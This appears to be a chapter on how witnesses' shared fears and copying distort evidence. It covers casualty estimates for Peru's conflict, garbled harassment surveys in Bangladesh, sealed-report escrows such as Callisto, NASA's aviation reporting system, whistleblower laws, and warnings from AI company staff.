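This simple formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change a person's chance of appearing on the other, and that everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list. In *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond*, Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle (2019) call these assumptions independence and homogeneity, and consider both unrealistic for deaths in armed conflicts. From conversations with victims' communities and local activists, they concluded that whether a death gets recorded depends mainly on logistics, such as whether interviewers can reach a remote village, and on how much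 survivors trust the interviewers.

The table shows what unequal trust does to the estimate. There are 1,000 victims in every row.

| Who speaks | Names on each list | Names on both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 30% chance of appearing on each list | 300 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Half are afraid (10% on each list) and half are not (50%) | 300 | 130 | 692 |
| Half mostly trust the first organisation and half the second (50% on one list, 10% on the other) | 300 | 50 | 1,800 |
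| Half never speak to anyone, and half have a 50% chance on each list | 250 | 125 | 500 |

When half the victims are afraid, the same unafraid people tend to appear on both lists. An investigator who doesn't know this will take the large overlap as a sign that the lists include most of the victims. If the investigator could tell who was afraid, the problem would disappear, because estimating each half separately gives 50 × 50 / 5 = 500 and 250 × 250 / 125 = 500. Statisticians often make separate estimates for different groups of victims, but nobody records who was afraid, so they group victims by place, period or killer as a substitute.

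Divided trust has the opposite effect. In Guatemala, where researchers first used capture–recapture to estimate deaths in a conflict, witnesses who trusted the Catholic Church's interviewers were less likely to talk to a coalition of mostly left-wing organisations, and vice versa. The two lists therefore shared fewer names than independent lists would have, which inflates the estimate unless statisticians allow for it. The researchers estimated more than 132,000 killings from three sources that together named more than 54,000 people.

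Total silence is the worst case. If half the victims never speak to anyone, the estimate of 500 is an accurate count of only the other half, and nobody can detect the mistake from the lists. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues think it implausible that someone could die or disappear unnoticed, but accept that some victims may be practically invisible to the people making lists. They describe a proposal to estimate, in such cases, only the number of people who had at least some minimum chance of being listed, instead of the full total. Harassment is harder to count than killing because often only the victim knows about it.

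A third list helps only partly. With three lists, statisticians can allow for dependence between any two of them, but they have to assume that this dependence is the same for people on the third list as for people not on it. If half the victims are afraid, a third list with the same 10% and 50% chances raises the estimate from 692 to about 802. Nobody can test the assumption, because it concerns the people who are on none of the lists, so a model can fit the recorded data exactly and still badly misestimate the number of people missing from it.

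Copying also lowers the estimate. One group documenting deaths in Syria told researchers that it copied published records from other groups. If the second organisation in the first row of the table added 100 names from the first organisation's list, the estimate would fall from 1,000 to 632. A statistician would then be too confident that few victims are missing, much as a listener who hears copied testimony is too confident that an event occurred.

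### The dead of Peru's internal conflict

Between 1980 and 2000, the Maoist guerrilla group Shining Path fought the Peruvian state. In 2003 Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated that the conflict had killed 69,280 people, although its six lists named only 21,951. The Irish Times' *Peru report says 69,000 died rebel violence* noted that the estimate was twice the previous official one. The commission attributed 46% of the deaths to Shining Path and 30% to the state.

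Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019) explain in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* how much that division of blame depended on who was asking. One human rights organisation attributed 92.5% of the deaths on its list to the state and 2.5% to Shining Path. The commission's interviewers, who reached many more victims of the guerrillas, attributed 34% to the state and 51% to Shining Path. Of the 9,336 killings by Shining Path on the six lists, 9,034 were on the commission's list and few were on any other.

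With so little overlap, the commission could not estimate Shining Path's killings directly in most of the country. Instead, it estimated the killings by Shining Path and the state together, then subtracted its estimate for the state alone.

Subtraction can go wrong when the families of the two sides' victims speak to different organisations. Suppose the victims with divided trust in the table are 500 people killed by guerrillas, whose families mostly trust the first organisation, and 500 killed by the army, whose families mostly trust the second. The combined estimate is 1,800, and the estimate for the army alone is 500, which is correct. Subtracting one from the other attributes 1,300 deaths to the guerrillas instead of 500. The commission divided the country into 59 regions and used a three-list model that allowed for some dependence, so its error may have been much smaller. But any error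 in the combined figure would have carried over into Shining Path's share.

The economist Silvio Rendón had long disputed the result. Global Voices' *Peru* (2012) reported his estimate of 28,000 dead and missing, 60% of them victims of the state. In 2019 he published a higher total of 48,000, but still found that the state had killed more people than Shining Path. He objected to the subtraction, so he estimated Shining Path's killings directly in the nine regions where the lists overlapped enough, then extrapolated to the other 50.

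Two of the commission's statisticians, Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, replied that this was unsound. Ball works at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which summarises their reply in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*. One of their objections is that regions with enough overlap are not typical. In the two-list formula, a larger overlap means a smaller estimate, so choosing regions for their overlap favours low estimates. For example, if a region has 100 victims and two independent lists of ten names each, the lists will share no name about a third of the time, and in those cases no estimate is possible. The estimates from the remaining cases average only 79.

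Their other objection, which is simpler and more damaging, is that Rendón's estimates are lower than the number of victims already named. A later government survey, the Census for Peace, had named 20,468 victims of the conflict. They matched these names to the older lists and counted 17,687 known victims of Shining Path, while Rendón had estimated a total of only 15,089. His 2012 estimate of all deaths is also lower than the 34,962 people now named in the combined lists.

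Rendón's figure of 15,089 is possible only if about 2,600 of the 17,687 are duplicates or errors. A defender of Rendón could argue that some of these people appear twice under different spellings, or that a government survey attributed too many cases to the guerrillas.

The Census for Peace also had enough victims of Shining Path for Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont to estimate each side's killings directly, without subtraction. Their model assumes that victims belong to hidden groups with different chances of appearing on each list. This is a way to separate the afraid from the unafraid without knowing who belongs to which group. They also used the model to divide about 3,200 killings by unidentified perpetrators, which the commission had grouped with killings by other perpetrators.

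| | Recommended estimate | Alternative estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Killed by Shining Path | 33,736 | 34,267 |
| Killed by the state | 22,331 | 29,391 |
| Killed by others | 2,099 | 2,232 |
| Total | 58,234 | 65,958 |
| 95% range for the total | 56,741 to 61,289 | 61,462 to 75,387 |

The two estimates use the same names but different starting assumptions. The recommended one mildly favours the assumption that victims were fairly likely to appear on a list, which lowers the total by about 7,700 deaths, nearly all of them killings by the state. An earlier version that did not divide the country into regions gave a total of 80,562. The author who drew the final regions did not see the estimates that the other two authors had calculated, to avoid choosing boundaries that produced a preferred result.

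The probability that Shining Path killed more people than the state is almost 100% in the recommended estimate and about 90% in the alternative. All three authors had worked on the commission's original study, so this is not independent confirmation, but their case about who killed more is stronger because they have thousands more names. The total number of deaths is much less certain. Both sides agree that the commission's subtraction was a weak method, but they still disagree about the people nobody listed.

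### Adding noise to the answers

Matching lists requires names or other identifying details, which a frightened witness may be least willing to give. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner suggested a way round this called randomised response. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with a die. The respondent rolls it where the interviewer can't see, says "yes" regardless of the truth if it lands on 1 or 2, and answers truthfully otherwise.

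Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission or was required by the die roll, but we can still calculate the true rate from the share of people who say "yes". If that share is 40%, the true rate is (0.40 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 10%. Each person who said "yes" has a 25% chance of having something to report.

The weakness is that respondents can ignore the die. People with nothing to report may say "no" even when the roll requires a "yes", because they don't want to incriminate their manager. If half of them do so, only 25% of respondents say "yes" and the formula gives an impossible rate of −12.5%. Each "yes" also reveals more, because it now has a 40% chance of being true. If everyone with nothing to report refuses to say "yes", every "yes" is genuine and the method no longer protects the people who give it.

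Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that such refusals are common. They also cite a laboratory study by Sylvain Chassang and Christian Zehnder, *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2019), which found that the protection randomised response provides breaks down over time. That matters more in a workplace than in a one-off opinion poll, because employees answer repeatedly and a manager can tell them how to answer.

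Chassang and Zehnder found that the protection did not break down when the survey itself added the noise, a method called hard garbling. The system records every "yes" as "yes", but also records a known share of the "no" answers as "yes". Unprompted inspections work on the same principle, because a manager can't infer from an inspection that somebody complained.

Suppose the system changes 20% of the "no" answers and ends up with complaints from 24% of workers. The true complaint rate is:

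(0.24 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 5%

A manager who gets hold of the records and finds a complaint next to a worker's name learns little. Only 5 of every 24 recorded complaints are real, so the probability that this worker complained is about 21%. The system always records a complaint when a worker makes one, and records one a fifth of the time when the worker doesn't, so a recorded complaint has a likelihood ratio of 5.

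Changing answers at random makes the total less precise. If a firm surveys 1,000 workers and the system decides separately whether to change each answer, the noise alone gives the 5% estimate a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the system instead chooses exactly 200 workers in advance and counts their answers as complaints whatever they say, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points. But a fixed number protects small groups less well. If a manager knows that the system chose exactly two people in a team of ten, and sees three complaints, at least one of the complaints must be real.

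### Garment workers in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a university institute telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each of these three questions, the interviewer read out a list of acts, and the worker answered "yes" if any had happened, without saying which.

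An earlier survey of Bangladeshi garment workers gave good reason to suspect that direct questions would miss a lot of harassment. In that survey, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it. For sexual harassment, the figures were 11% and 0%. Several people can witness one incident, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to hard garbling with a 20% rate. They also varied whether the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build rapport, and whether the survey asked for the worker's team and supervisor. The comparison group had direct questions, no extra rapport-building, and questions about the team.

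| | Comparison group | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |

The relative increases are so large partly because the comparison group was small. It had about 390 workers, so 1.5% is six people and 1.8% is seven. A more reliable comparison uses everyone who answered direct questions, with or without the other changes. In that comparison, garbling raised reports of physical harassment from 1.9% to 5.7%, of sexual harassment from 2.8% to 7.7%, and of threats from 8.7% to 13.5%. Reports of the two more serious types still roughly tripled, which is strong evidence that some workers had kept quiet because they feared being identified.

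The figures have hardly changed between versions of the paper. Boudreau and colleagues first reported increases of 288%, 269% and 46%, and their later abstract gives the same figures as the table. Their wording on the other two measures, rapport-building and removing team identifiers, has become firmer. In 2023 they wrote that these measures did not *significantly* increase reporting, and in the later abstract they wrote that the measures "do not increase reporting".

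The earlier wording fits the data better. Rapport-building raised reports of sexual harassment by an estimated 1.9 points, give or take about 3.6, so its effect could have been zero or as large as that of garbling. Removing questions about the team raised reports of physical harassment by nearly 3 points, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rapport may also have helped women but put men off, perhaps because all the interviewers were women.

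### Whether the workers understood the noise

Hard garbling can only reassure people who understand it and believe the survey works as described. The average worker in the study had less than seven years of schooling, but only about 9% of workers got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of those workers as having said "no", garbling still raised reports of each type of harassment by 3.6 to 3.8 points.

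The workers may have been responding to reassurance in the script rather than to the garbling itself. The garbling script told them that "our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue", and the direct version did not. To check this, the researchers ended by asking everyone directly about a sensitive matter, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers who had heard the garbling script were no more likely to say "yes". This is evidence against a general rise in trust, but it isn't conclusive, because workers may be much less afraid to complain about leave than about sexual harassment.

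Garbling also protects only the recorded answer. The worker still had to say "yes" aloud to an interviewer on the telephone and trust the interviewer to enter the right code. One interviewer did not follow the procedure, and the researchers discarded all 101 of her interviews. The interviewers worked for a respected outside institute that promised confidentiality, so a company that ran the same survey through its own personnel department might get a much smaller effect. Boudreau and colleagues accept that randomised response may be better for a one-off survey by an organisation that people have no reason to trust.

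Garbling may also put a complaint on file for a worker who said "no", and a manager who doesn't understand the system, or doesn't care, could punish that worker. In a follow-up two weeks later, the researchers found no sign that garbling had harmed workers' mental health or job satisfaction, but nobody had leaked the records, so the follow-up did not test whether managers would punish these workers.

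The study has no independent record of what the supervisors did, so it can't establish whether the additional complaints were true. Boudreau and colleagues assume that nobody complains falsely, because complaints are rare and carry a stigma. But deniability protects liars as well as victims, and the survey can't show how much deniability encouraged each. It measures how many people are willing to complain under garbling, which will overestimate harassment if many of them lie and underestimate it if many victims are still afraid.

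### What an employer can do with a garbled complaint

A complaint with a 21% chance of being real can't justify dismissing a supervisor. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests milder responses that would do little harm to an innocent person, such as a training seminar, a more thorough annual review or moving the worker to another team. Dismissal would need a separate investigation.

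Several garbled complaints about one supervisor can be much stronger evidence than a single one. If the system changes each "no" to a "yes" with a probability of 20%, a team of ten in which nobody complained has less than a one in a thousand chance of producing seven or more recorded complaints. That many complaints would give the employer good reason to investigate the supervisor without knowing which workers had complained. But the garbling protects workers less as real complaints become more common. Seven recorded complaints out of ten suggest a true rate of about 63%, and each would then have an 89% chance of being real. The noise would no longer hide those workers, so they would have to rely on their numbers for safety.

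The Bangladeshi results are also relevant to rules that require more than one complainant. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had a second. The figures were 72% and 17% for threats, and 25% and 14% for physical harassment. The researchers conclude that victims are isolated and that an employer who waits for a second complaint will miss most cases.

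That conclusion probably goes too far, because the estimates rest on an average of only seven workers per team, out of about 53 who were eligible. If 7.7% of workers would report sexual harassment under garbling, a team of 53 would have about four such workers. Teams usually had two supervisors, so the four may not all have had the same harasser, but many victims who looked isolated in the sample probably had a fellow victim who was not surveyed under garbling. An employer who wants corroboration should therefore survey the whole team before concluding that there is none.

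The employer's next step depends partly on how many teams are affected. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers told the manufacturer that dismissing every offending manager would be very costly, and that changing its existing managers' behavior might be better.

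## Sealed reports, immunity and legal protection

Garbling makes every recorded complaint doubtful, but other arrangements leave complaints unaltered. A third party, called an escrow, can keep a complaint sealed until someone else complains about the same person, an authority can promise not to punish whoever reports, or a law can forbid employers to retaliate. These arrangements are all meant to make a witness's decision to report depend less on what happened to the last person who did.

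### Filing under seal

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes an escrow for reports of sexual harassment at universities. A victim files an account that names the harasser, on the understanding that nobody will act on it until a fixed number of other accounts name the same person. Once that number is reached, the escrow holder sends all the accounts to the authorities together as a formal complaint. Victims can still complain openly at any time.

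A victim who files doesn't know whether she is the first or the second, only that her complaint won't come out alone. Accusations made years apart reach the authorities together, so nobody has to go first in public. Ayres and Unkovic think this also helps people who are unsure whether what happened to them, such as a professor's lingering hug, was harassment.

Suppose a manager has harassed five employees, and each would complain with probability 0.05 in public but 0.4 under seal. The chance that at least two complain is 2% in public and 66% under seal. The public figure may be too low, because one public complaint can encourage others. If each remaining victim joins in with probability 0.4 after a first complaint, the public figure rises to 20%. It remains well below 66% because there is a 77% chance that nobody makes the first complaint.

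### What sealing does for the evidence

When accusations are filed under seal, a later victim can't copy an earlier accusation because she hasn't heard it. The listener can therefore give her report its full likelihood ratio, unless the two victims have talked or read the same rumour. Ayres and Unkovic give the example of several students who each describe inappropriate hugging by the same professor. The shared detail is strong evidence if all the accounts were sealed, but if the first complaint was public, an investigator has to ask whether the later students borrowed the detail or reinterpreted an innocent hug after hearing the complaint.

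A sealed account is also dated, so, like a diary entry, it shows what the victim said before any public report. It is likely to be more accurate than her memory several years later. It is also likely to be more complete than a message to a friend, because the holder can ask about the details an investigator will need.

Ayres and Unkovic point out that a sealed report gives the accuser a fixed record, while a professor who first hears of the accusation years later may no longer be able to prove where he was that day. They also accept that accusers may be able to collude more easily under seal than in public. Investigators would have to look for signs that the accusers could not have known each other, such as having studied in different years and living in different cities.

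An investigator should also consider how many people could have filed a report. If a professor has taught 1,000 students and each has a one in 1,000 chance of making a false accusation, there is a 26% chance of two or more false accusations without collusion. If each student's chance is one in 10,000, the chance of two or more falls to 0.5%. Two reports naming the same person are therefore weaker evidence against someone who has dealt with thousands of people than against the manager of a small team, unless the details match too.

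### When an escrow backfires

Some people who would have complained openly will use the escrow instead, and their complaints may never be disclosed. Ayres and Unkovic simulated this with professors who each harass between one and four students. Without an escrow, each victim has a 10% chance of complaining. With an escrow, 5% of those who would have complained openly file under seal instead, as do 15% of those who would have stayed silent. Either two sealed accusations or one open accusation triggers an investigation.

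| Students harassed | Chance of an investigation without an escrow | Chance with an escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Average for all harassers | 27.3% | 31.2% |

The escrow helps against repeat offenders but makes a professor with one victim slightly safer. About 74% of the sealed accusations are never matched. When Ayres and Unkovic required three accusations instead of two, 97% went unmatched, and the average chance of an investigation fell to just below its level without an escrow.

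These figures rest on guesses, partly from informally asking professors and students, and the model leaves out false accusations, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size. An escrow helps where most victims are silent and does harm where most already complain. With the 10% figure, the benefit disappears once somewhere between 25% and 30% of the people who would have complained openly use the escrow instead.

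Cheng and Hsiaw also reach a mixed verdict, finding that an escrow can encourage reports or discourage them by making them harder to achieve. In the example of the five harassed employees, an employee who files under seal has an 87% chance of a match if the escrow requires two accusations, but only 18% if it requires four. Filing means reliving the experience and trusting a stranger with it, and fewer people will do that for an 18% chance. If the low chance cuts the filing rate from 40% to 20%, the chance of a match falls to 3%.

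Another worry is that an escrow closely resembles the two-accuser rule that made accusations so uninformative in Pei and Strulovici's model. They quote Keith Hiatt, of the Human Rights Center at Berkeley, who objected that such a system may entrench the belief that women need corroboration.

But an escrow removes one cause of the trouble in that model, the cost of accusing the manager alone. If a lone accusation stays sealed and costs nothing, a witness will file if:

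θ − ω > c × (1/q − (1 − γ))

The symbols are the same as before, but P, the witness's estimate of the chance that the other witness will make an accusation, no longer appears. Knowing that the other witness probably saw nothing therefore no longer puts a witness who saw an offence at a disadvantage.

With the invented figures from the earlier comparison of rules, 59% of witnesses who saw an offence would file, up from 31%. The likelihood ratio of an accusation rises from 1.9 to 2.7, and the chance that the manager offends falls from 67% to 60%. The improvement is modest because the escrow protects a lone liar as much as a lone victim, so false accusations also rise, from 16% to 22%. The manager still never commits a second offence. A leak would undo the benefit by exposing lone accusers to retaliation again, and everyone who heard about it would have the same reason to distrust the escrow.

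### Callisto

Callisto, a US organisation, built a working escrow for victims of sexual assault. According to the New York Health Foundation, its early version for universities let students keep a time-stamped record, send it to the school, or have the system notify the school only if another student named the same person.

A later version stopped sending matches straight to the school. Anjana Rajan of Callisto explained in a 2019 talk that the system encrypts the perpetrator's name, and that only a lawyer working as a counsellor can decrypt it, once a second user has named the same person. The lawyer contacts each user separately and can then put them in touch. This gives victims more control, since a match doesn't start a complaint they may not want. But once they have spoken to each other, their accounts are no longer independent, so an investigator would need to know what each had written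 beforehand.

The escrow doesn't guarantee that such a record exists. Callisto's matching system and incident log are separate tools, and a survivor can use either without the other. Two people who match using only the matching system have independently named the same man, but have left no sealed account of what he did. Two victims of the same man might also fail to match. West Virginia University tells its students that a user must enter a unique identifier for the offender, such as a social media handle. The two victims might know him by different identifiers.

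Over half a million students on 38 campuses had access to Callisto by the end of the 2021–22 academic year, according to its *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. Callisto says that 15% of the entries in its matching system resulted in a match during a two-year pilot. An unmatched entry is not evidence of a false accusation, because some offenders have only one victim and many victims will never have used the system.

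The rate is lower than the 26% in Ayres and Unkovic's simulation, but match rates vary widely between escrows. At Yale in 2004, graduating students submitted 5,143 names of people they were attracted to, and the escrow found 856 mutual pairs, which accounted for a third of the entries. A Nebraska court programme that accepted sealed settlement offers received 252 and settled one case. A match rate doesn't show whether the victims would otherwise have stayed silent, or whether anyone then stopped the offender. To find out, Callisto would need to compare campuses that have the escrow with similar ones that don't.

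### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

An escrow does little for a witness who fears punishment for their own part in an event. Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

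In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, invited people to report incidents to it. It offered a limited waiver of discipline in return, according to the NASA paper *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. AOPA, a pilots' association, says the FAA had received no reports after six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a system, "you cannot be the recipient of the information".

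NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in April 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, the NASA researcher who managed it. Both programmes offered a waiver, so sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably explains much of the difference, though other things changed too. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how aviation organisations had opposed the first programme because they believed the FAA had manipulated data from an earlier study of near collisions. They agreed to recommend the new programme to their members after some changes, including the removal of airlines' names from the database.

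Anyone can report aviation safety problems to NASA, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The reporter's name is on a detachable strip of the form, which NASA stamps and returns as a receipt without keeping a copy. Staff delete other identifying details, then publish some of the reports and alert the FAA to urgent hazards. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to seek reporters' identities or use their reports to punish anyone, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. It also claims that nobody has breached confidentiality under NASA's management.

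The waiver covers only penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller, it can still record the violation. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person reported the incident to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found that person in violation in the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence.

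The original 1976 waiver covered everyone involved in an incident if any one of them reported it. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish this "blanket immunity" in 1979 because he thought it prevented the agency from enforcing its rules, but he compromised after the aviation community protested. Under the present rule, each person has to file a report to be protected. If a captain and a first officer fly at the wrong altitude, neither is protected by the other's report, so each has a reason to file whatever the other does. This is close to what one would want from independent witnesses, although two people who share a cockpit can easily agree on a story beforehand.

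NASA's reporting system gives the least protection to someone who reports deliberate wrongdoing. Suppose a mechanic writes that a manager ordered staff to forge maintenance records. If NASA's staff judge this to be information about a crime, they must send it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the mechanic's name still attached. The waiver also restrains only the FAA, so it doesn't stop an airline from dismissing a mechanic whose identity it has guessed. The system is therefore a poor model for exposing fraud, though it is a good one for learning about honest mistakes and confusing charts.

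### Why the number of reports is not an accident rate

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received over 2.3 million reports, and NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. These totals are not evidence that flying is becoming more dangerous, because the number of reports also depends on how much people fly. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, then rose to 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The 39% drop in 2020 mostly reflects a fall in flying, as the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet that year.

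Even the number of reports per flight would depend on both how often incidents happen and how willing people are to report them, as Edmondson's hospital error rates did. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes NASA's favourable view of the 2023 surge in reports. Reports to the voluntary programme run by ACSF, a charter-flight safety organisation, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives better safety and lower participation as possible explanations.

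The FAA advises against using the NASA reports to estimate trends or how common a problem is. Some groups report more readily than others, and some people report mainly to reduce their own punishment. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that staff don't verify what reporters say. When several people report the same incident, staff combine their reports into a single record. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

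None of this matters much for finding hazards. If two crews from different airlines say that the same chart misled them, the FAA can look at the chart without knowing how many other crews were confused and said nothing.

### Laws against retaliation

A law that forbids retaliation can protect witnesses to deliberate wrongdoing, but it may also attract false reports, such as those from unproductive employees trying to avoid dismissal. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment. When participants only had to claim a belief in wrongdoing to be protected, they made more truthful reports and more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate, which weakened deterrence. These problems were smaller when protection required evidence.

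More reports of lower quality can still leave a listener better informed. Suppose that protection raises the chance of a true report from 0.3 to 0.6 and of a false one from 0.02 to 0.08. The likelihood ratio of one report falls from 15 to 7.5. But the ratio for silence from five witnesses falls from 0.19 to 0.016, which makes their silence much stronger evidence that nothing happened. However, if nothing happened, the chance of at least one false report from the five rises from 10% to 34%. An investigator with enough staff to check every report would welcome the change, while one who can check only a few might start ignoring them, as the prosecutors in the experiment tended to.

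Requiring evidence would deny protection to an employee who saw a manager falsify a record but has no copy of it, and to one who was honestly mistaken. Witnesses unsure whether their proof is good enough would again have a shared reason to stay silent.

Employees have good reason to doubt that a law will protect them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had been given significantly different responsibilities. The figure depends partly on the employees' own accounts and covers only frauds that became public, so it may overstate the danger of an ordinary internal complaint. But colleagues deciding whether to speak are likely to have heard about these public cases.

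Rewards compensate for retaliation instead of preventing it. The False Claims Act lets people who sue over fraud against the government keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

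A reward that depends on winning the case appeals more to honest witnesses than to liars. If the reward is 1,000, and an honest witness has a 30% chance of winning while a liar has a 1% chance, its expected value is 300 for the honest witness and 10 for the liar. The False Claims Act also generally bars a second person from suing over the same fraud. This gives employees a strong reason not to wait for a colleague to go first, since they may lose the reward. But it also gives a second witness less reason to come forward, which is a disadvantage for an investigator.

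### Matching the arrangement to the dependence

| Arrangement | Dependence it reduces | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Waiting for a first accuser, and copying an earlier account | Shared distrust of the holder, and secret collusion |
| Immunity with a separate recipient | Shared fear of the authority that punishes mistakes | Shared fear of the employer, and agreement on a story beforehand |
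| Law against retaliation | Shared fear of dismissal | Copying, and shared doubt that the law works |
| Reward for the first to report | Waiting for others | Copying, and a shared fear that the reward doesn't outweigh |

Even when witnesses are offered protection, they can all stay silent because they distrust whoever is supposed to provide it. The clearest example is the FAA's first programme, which promised pilots a waiver, but pilots stayed silent for six months. The same could happen with the five harassed employees. If the manager is guilty and they all trust the escrow, it will still release nothing 34% of the time, so the absence of a release has a likelihood ratio of about 0.34 if false matches are very rare. If there is an even chance that they all distrust the escrow and would file no more readily than in public, the ratio is 0.66. An organisation that wants to treat silence as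 evidence therefore has to find out whether its staff trust the system, and it can't learn this from the fact that nobody uses it.

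## Warnings from staff at AI companies

Staff at the companies that build the most capable AI systems can see risks that outsiders cannot check. Many own shares in their employer, so speaking out can cost them far more than a salary. Since 2024 some have warned publicly that the work is dangerous, but most have said nothing. Debate over what this silence means has centred on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because of the contracts it used to give departing staff and because it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

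### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been giving departing employees strict non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. According to TechRepublic, anyone who broke one could allegedly lose their vested equity (company shares they had already earned). On 18 May the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "embarrassed" by this possibility and that OpenAI would change the agreement.

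People who have left a company normally have less to lose by criticising it than people who still work there, so their silence is better evidence that they have nothing to report. At OpenAI, however, the threat to their shares gave former staff a shared reason to keep quiet, so anyone who didn't know about the agreements would have treated their silence as stronger evidence than it was. The agreements restricted criticism but not praise, so former employees' praise of OpenAI was also weak evidence.

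Workers at leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work, according to a government-commissioned report from March 2024 that Perrigo (2024) described in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*.

On 4 June thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The letter asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, let staff raise concerns anonymously with regulators and independent organisations, support open criticism, and end retaliation against whistleblowers.

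Every signatory of the letter who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Changing the exit agreement made it less risky for former staff to speak, but did not protect current staff, who could still lose their jobs. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) credits the letter with ending the non-disparagement agreements, but Altman had promised the change more than two weeks before the letter appeared.

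Platformer complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. The signatories explained in their letter that "broad confidentiality agreements" still prevented them from voicing their concerns. A warning without details is hard to check, so it deserves less weight than a specific one. But the missing details are not a sign that the signatories had nothing specific to tell, because people bound by such agreements would leave details out even if they had them.

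In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements required them to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said it had never barred such disclosures, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises the policy for saying little about specific protections and for sending reports to OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against those reports. Pilots had a similar objection in 1975, when the agency that could suspend their licences asked them to send it reports of their mistakes.

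Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment. Kokotajlo also suspected that other safety researchers had resigned for reasons like his, but he could not speak to all of their motives, so his account should count as one report rather than one for each resignation.

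### From 13 names to 1,386

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories. The number later reached 1,386. One of them, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading companies, in a post quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

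That is more than a hundred times as many names as in 2024, but signing had also become much less risky. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Employees of either company had little reason to fear punishment for agreeing with their leaders, and some may have signed to please them. The statement was also easier for companies to accept because it asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, while the 2024 letter accused AI companies of having "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes it.

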